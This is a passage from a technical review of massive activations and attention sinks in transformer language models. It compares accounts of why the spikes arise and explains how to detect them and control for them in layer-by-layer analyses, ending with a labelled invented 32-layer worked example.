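| Attention gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One attention gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Standard, trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

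Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, which limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. The QK variant applies the input normalisation only to queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each entry separately, so one huge entry cannot shrink the others in its row. All three designs greatly reduced the spike but kept the attention sinks, and their perplexities ranged from 9.8 to 10.0.

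An attention gate multiplies the output of the attention block by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token's hidden state. With a separate gate for each channel or head, the sinks and the large spikes nearly disappeared. Fixed gates, which do not depend on the input, left a sink ratio of 41% to 44% and spikes of about 1,800 to 1,900. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate, because a gate can turn off a head's output without the head sending its attention to an empty token.

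The last row of the table shows the opposite combination, with few sinks and a spike ten times the usual size. Spike size also varied with training settings that did not improve the model. Without weight decay, the largest activation reached 12,275 while perplexity rose to 10.4.

These results are good evidence that a 7B model can predict text equally well without spikes in the thousands. They do not show that any of the designs is better, since differences of 0.1 in perplexity could be noise. Some of the remaining values exceed 100, and without the median magnitudes we cannot tell whether they still count as massive activations. Sandwich normalisation does not always prevent massive activations, since Gemma-2-2B also normalises its block outputs and still develops them.

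### By-product, bias, brake or regulator

Sun, Canziani and colleagues interpret spikes as a by-product of the pre-norm design, which lets unbounded values accumulate in the residual stream. They argue that standard models use the spikes to form attention sinks but do not require them. The main objection is that alternative designs may do the same job in another way. When adding a gate removes a model's spikes, the model may still need what the spikes did, and the gate may now provide it.

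Sun, Chen and colleagues regard massive activations as implicit biases, constants that the model stores at tokens with little meaning of their own. The experiment that replaced these activations with their averages supports this view. They also trained models with explicit key and value vectors added to the attention blocks as biases, and these models did not develop massive activations.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) describes sinks and massive activations as two limits on the mixing of tokens. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens by drawing attention away from them, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. In the paper's interventions, fully suppressing massive activations weakened the sinks, but removing the sink token's value vector restored them. A sink seems to require a token that passes on almost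 nothing, and massive activations are one way of producing such a token. The paper lists gates among the components that remove massive activations and largely preserve sinks, which does not match the results for per-channel and per-head gates in the 7B experiments.

Chen and Yao look at training instead. A network learns from gradients, which pass backwards through the layers and indicate how each value should change. If $g_i$ is the gradient that arrives at the attention output of token $i$, the gradient for the value vector of token $k$ is

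$$\nabla_{v_k} = \sum_{i\ge k} A_{i,k}\, g_i .$$

A token that many later tokens attend to also receives gradients from them. In a text of 64 tokens where every later token gives the first one 70% of its attention, the attention weights on the first token sum to about 45, compared with an average of 0.3 for the other tokens. RMSNorm shrinks the gradients of activation vectors with large norms, so a massive activation at the first token would offset this concentration. Chen and Yao found that the gradients shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the norm.

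To test the idea, they trained models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters in which each value vector $v$ is replaced by

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\, v .$$

This change, called V-scale, barely affects long value vectors but shrinks short ones, such as those of sinks, and weakens their gradients. The models with V-scale kept their sinks, but the first token's norm clearly fell, and validation loss was slightly lower than in standard models. Chen and Yao interpret this as support for the gradient account. But V-scale also reduces what the sink token passes on in the forward pass. Under the brake account, this would also make the spikes smaller, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

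In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained two models with the Pythia-410M architecture, one with attention gates and one without. The gates reduced the average attention to the first token from 0.084 to 0.013, and the largest activation from 320 to 67. The first token's value gradient fell from 25 times that of other tokens to about 6 times. Because all three fell together, this comparison also does not show which caused which.

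Researchers also disagree about whether massive activations cause attention sinks or result from them. Shi and colleagues argue that sinks follow from massive activations and are not an artifact of the softmax, because sinks appear in the layers after the activations spike. Chen and Yao argue that sinks come first and create pressure for the model to develop these spikes. Both could be right, since the order of layers in a finished model need not match the order of events in training. The 7B models that kept their sinks without large spikes show that sinks can form in other ways.

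*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) argues that very large values also move hidden states away from points where a network's response changes abruptly, so small disturbances of the input matter less. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, 59% of predictions survived a deliberate disturbance of the input. Only 2% did when the four largest activations were set to zero, compared with 57% when four random ones were. But accuracy without a disturbance also fell, from 63% to 26%, so zeroing the largest activations may simply have broken the model. The paper's theory leaves out attention and normalisation. The large values in its GPT and Pythia models also occur at every token, so they are closer to outlier dimensions than to massive activations as defined in the first section.

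### An outlier in a protected channel

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, June 2026) tested a different version of the by-product idea. A transformer uses the residual stream both to store intermediate results and to read out its answer. If outliers arise because one stream has to do both, a separate channel for the answer should stay free of them.

Vemula split the residual stream in two. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream, while a protected stream only accumulates copies of the scratch stream's content. The model decodes only the protected stream. The table compares models with 290 million parameters. The ratio is the largest dimension's average magnitude divided by the median dimension's. The last column is the largest dimension's magnitude at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

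| Stream | Ratio | Share of layers in which the same dimension is largest | First token relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 92% | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 50% | 2.63 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 58% | 3.36 |
| Protected stream with a stronger penalty on writing to it | 6.3 | 96% | 4.69 |

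The protected stream also developed an outlier, smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated on the first token. Penalising writes to that stream concentrated the outlier further. A model with 160 million parameters gave similar results. Vemula concludes that models rebuild the outlier wherever they read their answer from, which suggests that the outlier serves a function rather than being a by-product.

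The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly. The outlier may have been carried over into the protected stream instead of rebuilt there, because it is in the same dimension as the scratch stream's outlier and the map that copies content between the two streams starts as the identity. The blocks also read the scratch stream through RMSNorm, so the explanation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues would predict outliers in that stream too. Finally, the standard model's outlier is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so that model lacks the typical first-token spike that the protected stream is supposed to have rebuilt.

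The ratios of 6 to 28 are not comparable to the factor of 1,000 that defines a massive activation. A value 1,000 times the median at one token in a thousand would only double its dimension's average, so the ratio is better at detecting outlier dimensions than spikes at single tokens. Vemula acknowledges that the models are small and that each configuration was trained only once.

### What each account implies for an analyst

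If a spike is a constant bias, leaving it out of a measurement loses no information about the text. In that case, an analyst who needs to intervene in the model should set the spike to its average, because setting it to zero would break the computation. If spikes and sinks limit mixing between tokens, the hidden states of ordinary tokens depend on them. Leaving the spiked rows out of a measurement doesn't change those hidden states, but intervening on the spikes would.

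If the gradient account is right, the size of a spike mattered mainly during training, so a large norm in the finished model is little help in working out what a layer computes. If the by-product account is right, models with a different normalisation can serve as comparisons, provided that changing the normalisation altered little else.

A distorted measure is unreliable under any of these accounts. For example, BERT clearly uses its outlier dimensions, but they still distort the cosine similarities in its late layers.

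An outlier may mark a real change in how the model processes its input at that depth, even if a different design could have avoided the outlier. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the spiked tokens from layer 3 onwards, directly after the spike appears, so the norm curve locates this change correctly.

### Comparing matched models layer by layer

Models that differ only in their spikes would allow a direct test of claims about depth. Kim and colleagues come closest to this by comparing a standard model with a gated one. In the standard model, the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than the others in the middle and late layers, while in the gated model its norm stays closer to the rest. They also trained linear probes at every layer to predict the next token. Once the probes had converged, their loss was comparable in the two models, with or without the first position.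 This suggests that spikes and sinks do not greatly change how well a linear probe can predict the next token from a layer. The result partly fills the gap in probe comparisons noted in the previous section, although probes for concepts such as sentiment could behave differently.

Kim and colleagues also measured effective rank layer by layer in a gated model with about a billion parameters, and found that it was higher after the gate than before it. But this compares two points within one model, and it measures the output of the attention block, not the residual stream, so it cannot show whether the entropy valley would disappear in a model without spikes.

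No one seems to have published norm, similarity, CKA and entropy curves for matched models with and without spikes. The standard 7B model and the QK variant of sandwich normalisation would suit this comparison better than gated models, which lose their sinks as well as their spikes. The two have similar perplexities and sink ratios, but their largest activations are 3,818 and 92 respectively. If both models had an entropy valley or a block of near-identical layers, large spikes could not be the only cause. If only the standard model had one, the analyst would still need to recompute its curves without the spiked tokens, because the different normalisation could also affect how the hidden states of ordinary tokens change with depth.

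## How to detect outliers and control for them

Most analysts have one trained model and its stored hidden states, and can't train matched models with and without spikes. They can still check whether outliers distort a depth curve by recomputing it without the tokens or dimensions that dominate it. The right removal depends on whether the outlier is a row (token), a column (dimension) or a single entry of the hidden-state matrix.

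### The cases compared

| Claim about depth | Measure | What dominated | Control | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states are longest in the middle layers (LLaMA2-7B, Qwen3-8B) | Average norm | A few entries, mostly at the first token | Leaving out the spiked tokens, or using the median | Slow growth of ordinary tokens in many models |
| Late layers lose word meaning (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet) | Cosine similarity | One to five columns | Timkey and van Schijndel standardised every dimension | Late layers matched human judgments about as well as middle layers |
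| Long runs of layers hold the same representation (ResNets) | Linear CKA | 1–10% of the rows, each an image | Nguyen and colleagues left these images out | The block disappeared |
| Early layers are nearly identical (LLaDA-8B) | Cosine between layers | One column | Conzelmann and colleagues zeroed dimension 3848 in the calculation | Less similarity, but still more than in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Middle layers compress the text (LLaMA3 8B) | Matrix entropy | The BOS row | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues kept the spike from forming | No entropy valley |
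| Representations change abruptly at layer 4 (Pythia 12B) | Cosine between covariance matrices | Two columns | Belrose and colleagues removed both | A gradual change |
| Middle layers are best for probing (several models) | Probe accuracy | Not known | No published comparison at every layer | Open |

A control designed for the wrong kind of outlier has little effect. Dropping the first token, for example, would have changed almost nothing in LLaDA-8B, because dimension 3848 is large at every token. The entropy result is weaker evidence than the others because its control changed the model as well as the measurement.

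### Which tokens the software includes

Default settings often determine whether the data include a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. TransformerLens, an open library for recording activations, adds one to the start of text strings by default, even for most models trained without it. Its reference page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, explains that attention heads often use the first position as a resting place and so lose information about whatever token is there. The default does not apply to input supplied as token numbers, and it is off for BLOOM models. A newer copy of the code, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, advises users to turn the setting off for text fragments.

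The library also changes the hidden states of models with LayerNorm, an older normalisation that subtracts each row's mean before rescaling it. By default, the library removes that mean from everything the blocks write to the residual stream. This leaves the predictions unchanged, but a spike of 3,000 in one of GPT-2's 768 dimensions shifts each of the others by about −3.9. Similarities computed from these hidden states can therefore differ from those computed with other software.

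Many studies exclude only padding, the filler added to short texts to bring them to a common length. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* stacks all other tokens for its CKA scores. Faumi and Sumanathilaka record activations with TransformerLens and average them over all non-padding positions. If they kept the library's default of prepending a BOS token, every average includes that token.

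*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, during debugging, averages over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. A single early token dominated each average, so the study excluded position 0 for all left-to-right models.

Developers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had to address the same problem. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and its developers judge it partly by its squared error. If the hidden state of a text's first token has norm 3,000 and those of the other 99 tokens have norm 10, an SAE that rebuilt the first perfectly and returned zeros for the rest would still account for 99.9% of the sum of squares.

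Developers use different rules for excluding tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens. It also divides all activations at a given site by one fixed number, because norms vary by orders of magnitude between layers. This puts the layers on a common scale but preserves any imbalance between tokens within a layer.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) excludes tokens by position. It joins documents into sequences of 2,048 tokens and drops the first position of each sequence, the only one that can attend only to itself. It keeps the end-of-text markers between documents, which Gemma Scope's rule would remove.

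*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of seven Qwen models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Qwen-Scope's developers filtered out activations with large norms but did not specify the threshold, so it evaluated the SAEs with cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. A norm filter can catch delimiters that the other two rules miss. But it removes more tokens at layers with spikes, so a comparison across depth would use different tokens at different layers.

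*ScopeSAE* (2026) instead rescales the hidden states it combines from many layers, normalising each one by its own mean and standard deviation. All token vectors then have about the same length, but a spiked token's vector still consists almost entirely of its spike.

### Statistics to compute at every layer

Four numbers per layer reveal most outliers. With $H$ as the hidden-state matrix and $h_t$ as the row of token $t$, they are

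$$\text{peak ratio} = \frac{\max |H_{t,j}|}{\mathrm{median}\,|H_{t,j}|}, \qquad \text{token share} = \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{top tokens}} \lVert h_t\rVert^2}{\sum_{t}\lVert h_t\rVert^2},$$

$$\text{dimension share} = \frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top dims}}\sum_t H_{t,j}^2}{\sum_{t,j} H_{t,j}^2}, \qquad \text{component share} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the principal components, computed after subtracting each dimension's mean. The top 1% of tokens would hold 1% of the sum of squares if all tokens had equal norms, and the top three of 4,096 dimensions would hold 0.07% if all dimensions contributed equally. Together, the three shares indicate the kind of outlier.

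| Top tokens | Top dimensions | First component | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Massive activations |
| Low | High | Low | An outlier dimension with nearly the same value at every token |
| Low | High | High | An outlier dimension that varies between tokens |
| High | Low | High | High-norm tokens that point the same way and owe their length to many dimensions |
| Low | Low | High | A dominant direction that mixes many dimensions |

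The analyst should compute these shares on texts of the same length as those in the analysis, because a first token's share falls as texts get longer. A large outlier can also hide a smaller one, so the analyst should recompute the shares after removing each outlier.

The next step is to record which tokens and dimensions produce the outliers at each layer. Sorting the top tokens into BOS markers, other first tokens, full stops, line breaks and the rest shows whether the outliers occur only at position 0. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, massive activations appear only in intermediate layers, in few dimensions and at few tokens, and the affected dimensions spike together in almost fixed ratios. A candidate without these properties may be an outlier dimension or a recording error.

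Another way to find the affected rows is to plot each row's projection onto the first principal component. Nguyen and colleagues found that these projections formed two groups in networks with a block of similar layers, but only one group in networks without such a block.

High cosine similarity with the first token can reveal further sinks. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* reports that later sinks in its speech-recognition model aligned with the BOS token from layer 2 onwards, while other tokens were orthogonal to these sinks. The similarity cut-off has to be chosen carefully because *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that ordinary tokens in Llama models gradually become more similar to the sink with depth.

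*OrthoRank* finds that the sink token's hidden state barely changes direction after the layer where the sink appears, while other tokens' hidden states gradually change until they are dissimilar between distant layers. A token whose hidden state keeps nearly the same direction through the middle layers may therefore be a sink, even if its norm is unremarkable.

Newer designs need the same checks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gave each head an extra learned logit that could absorb unneeded attention, as in GPT-OSS, but the first token still received substantial attention in several heads. Attention weights need a separate check because sinks can form without massive activations.

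### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Remedy | Suited to | Assumes | Misses | Can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop sink tokens | A few dominant rows | These tokens hold nothing relevant to the claim | Outlier dimensions, and sinks not on the list | Information stored at special tokens or delimiters |
| Zero named dimensions | A few dominant columns | The other dimensions are sufficient | Dominant directions that mix many dimensions | Whatever the zeroed dimensions encode |
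| Scale rows to unit length | Rows of very different lengths | Length is irrelevant to the claim | Outlier dimensions | Real changes in norm |
| Standardise | Columns of very different scales | Every dimension deserves equal weight | Directions shared by many dimensions | Differences in scale that carry information |
| Use medians over tokens | Averages of one number per token | The typical token is what matters | Outlier dimensions at every token | Effects confined to a few tokens |
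| Use ranks within a hidden state | Comparisons of two vectors | The order of the values is enough | Dominant directions made up of many moderate values | The size of differences |
| Remove leading components | Dominant directions that mix many dimensions | The largest directions hold nothing relevant | Outliers beyond the number removed | Meaning, if the largest directions carry it |

In image models, dropping outlier tokens can discard useful information. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and some background patches develop very large norms. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that, in earlier probing experiments, these patches retained little local detail, such as their position, but worked better than other patches as the only input for classifying the whole image. An analyst who dropped them could wrongly conclude that a layer lacks information about the whole image, when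 those patches contain it.

Analysing such tokens separately may therefore be better. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) does this for DINOv2, an image model from Meta, by training separate SAEs on the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms at layer 8 and on the ordinary patches. For language models, *Breaking the Block* reports that altering the activations of special tokens through SAEs can improve the generated text.

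Scaling rows to unit length does not correct for outlier dimensions. It leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, because the cosine already divides by both vectors' norms.

Ranking the values within each hidden state limits an outlier dimension's influence without deleting the dimension. However large its value, it can only take the highest or lowest rank, so in a vector with 768 dimensions it can add at most 0.004 to the rank correlation between two hidden states. Timkey and van Schijndel note that ranking also requires no averages over a corpus, so sink tokens elsewhere in the data cannot affect the comparison of two ordinary tokens.

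The usual rule is to remove one leading component for every hundred dimensions, or 41 for a model with 4,096, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that the results depend heavily on how many are removed.

An analyst who combines these remedies should drop the sink tokens before computing means, standard deviations or principal components, because a few sinks can determine all three.

### Standardising with the sink tokens included

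Suppose a dimension has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary tokens, but one token in 100 has a value of 1,000. The mean over all tokens is 10, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{99\times 1 + 1{,}000^2}{100} - 10^2} \approx 99.5.$$

After standardisation, the ordinary tokens have values around −0.10 in this dimension, with a spread of only 0.01, compared with 1 in other dimensions. Their variance is therefore about a ten-thousandth of what it should be. Longer texts reduce the problem only slowly. With one outlier token in 1,000, the standard deviation before standardisation is 31.6, and with one in 10,000 it is still about 10.

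This loss matters little if the measure combines thousands of dimensions and only two or three have spikes. Timkey and van Schijndel computed their means and standard deviations over a whole corpus, and standardisation was still their most successful correction. The loss is serious if the affected dimension carries the information being studied, as a single dimension can in fine-tuned models. The spike is usually present only between an early and a late layer, so the dimension would disappear from the standardised data between those layers. The accuracy of a probe that relied on it would drop in the middle layers entirely because of the standardisation.

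Scaling with the mean and standard deviation of the ordinary tokens alone restores their variation but leaves the sink with a value of 1,000 in one dimension. In a hidden state with 4,096 standardised dimensions, an ordinary token has a squared norm of about 4,096, so the 99 ordinary tokens total about 405,000. The sink's one large value adds 1,000,000, which is 71% of the sum of squares. Scaling with the median and interquartile range also leaves the sink's value very large, although the sink hardly affects those two statistics. To remove its influence, the analyst needs to leave the sink out of both the scaling and the measure.

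Dimensions that barely vary cause the opposite problem. If a dimension has a value of about 30 at every token, with a standard deviation of 0.001, standardisation magnifies its variation a thousandfold, even though that variation may be only rounding error.

### Comparisons with random removals

Removing any data can change a measure. The simplest way to estimate how much change to expect is to remove the same number of random ordinary tokens or dimensions, repeat this many times and record the spread of results. If dropping one suspected token from each text changes the layer-by-layer curve far more than dropping any other token, the suspected token dominated the measure. For first tokens, it also helps to drop the token at another fixed position, such as the second, because random tokens differ from the first in position as well.

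If removing a part changes the measure a lot, that part dominated the measure, but the original curve wasn't necessarily wrong. Even when high-variance dimensions carry meaning, removing them always changes a variance-based measure more than removing random dimensions does. In the sentence encoders Parupudi studied, removing the leading directions improved agreement with human labels only in models where one dimension dominated.

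The analyst therefore needs evidence that does not depend on that measure, such as human judgments or performance on a task. Conzelmann and colleagues also used the models' weights. For each weight matrix $W$, they measured how slowly the largest eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ fall off, which some researchers take to indicate how strongly a layer has been trained. LLaDA-8B's early layers looked much more strongly trained than its later ones, while Llama-3.1-8B's layers were far more even. This suggests that LLaDA's early layers are not similar merely because training left them doing almost nothing. But this interpretation relies on a theory about training, and the outlier may have shaped the same weights.

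It is safer to choose the rule for handling outliers on separate texts before plotting anything by depth. Three norm cut-offs, four numbers of removed dimensions and the choice of whether to standardise allow 24 versions of a curve, and an analyst who saw them all could pick the one that fits a theory. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separates its data in a similar way, using 50,000 activations to set norm thresholds and up to 100,000 others for evaluation.

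Finally, readers need to see the uncorrected curve beside the corrected one. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) excludes BOS and padding tokens from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then evaluates raw and whitened versions separately. Whitening standardises the data and removes correlations between dimensions. If the two versions agree, the scaling had little effect on the conclusion.

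### An invented 32-layer profile

An analyst wants to know whether the middle layers of a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions compress their input. The analyst computes the entropy of the hidden-state matrix for each of 200 texts, each 100 tokens long, and averages it over the texts. The average is 4.09 nats in layers 1 and 2, drops to 0.08 at layer 3, and rises to 0.31 at layer 21 and 0.73 at layer 31. This looks like early mixing, strong compression and a partial recovery.

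The analyst sets aside 50 texts and computes the detection statistics on them before interpreting the curve. The token share covers the two tokens with the largest norms in each text.

| Layers | Peak ratio | Top two tokens | Top dimension | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 9 | 2% | Under 1% | 2% |
| 3–20 | 10,000 | 99% | 99% (dimension 900) | 99% |
| 21–30 | 10,000 | 93% | 93% (dimension 900) | 99% |
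| 31–32 | 300 | 2% | 90% (dimension 2001) | 2% |

From layer 3 to layer 30, the first token and the first full stop dominate because they have massive activations in dimension 900, with values of 1,000 and 500. In layers 31 and 32, dimension 2001 holds 90% of the sum of squares, but the first principal component explains only 2% of the variance, so dimension 2001 must have nearly the same value at every token. When the analyst drops the two tokens with massive activations and recomputes the shares, dimension 2001 also dominates layers 21 to 30, where the massive activations had hidden it. Its value is 30 at every remaining token.

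The analyst now commits to dropping a token from all 32 layers if its norm exceeds ten times the median norm at any layer, so every point on the curve describes the same tokens. The analyst then subtracts each dimension's mean over the remaining tokens, which is enough for dimension 2001 because it hardly varies. In a separate comparison, the analyst drops two random ordinary tokens from each text instead of the spiked ones. The next table gives the entropy in nats for the other 150 texts.

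| Layers | All tokens | Two random tokens dropped | Spiked tokens dropped | Spiked tokens dropped, then means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 3–11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 12–20 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| 21–30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 4.09 |
| 31–32 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 4.09 |

Removing random tokens has no visible effect, so the drop at layer 3 comes from the two spiked tokens. With only the spiked tokens removed, the curve shows a new collapse at layer 21, caused by dimension 2001. The original curve's two rises are also artifacts. Entropy rises at layer 21 because a second dominant direction joins the first, and again at layer 31 because the spikes disappear.

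The result also depends on the cut-off and on the decision to apply it across all layers. From layer 21, dimension 2001 raises the norm of ordinary tokens from 10 to about 32. If an analyst applied a cut-off of 20 times the median at each layer separately, the full stop would exceed it up to layer 20 but fall below it afterwards. The corrected entropy of layers 21 to 30 would then be 0.32 instead of 4.09, and the analyst would report a late collapse caused by the filter.

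A small dip remains in layers 12 to 20. The entropy falls by 0.41 nats, equivalent to going from 60 equally used directions to 40. In the original curve, this dip appeared as a difference of less than 0.01. The analyst should repeat the calculation with cut-offs of 5 and 20, with rows scaled to unit length after removing the spiked tokens, and without full stops or line breaks. If the dip persists, the ordinary tokens occupy fewer directions in those layers. To call it compression, the analyst would also have to show that the layers discard detail, for example by testing whether a probe identifies the input words less accurately there than at layers 11 and 21.
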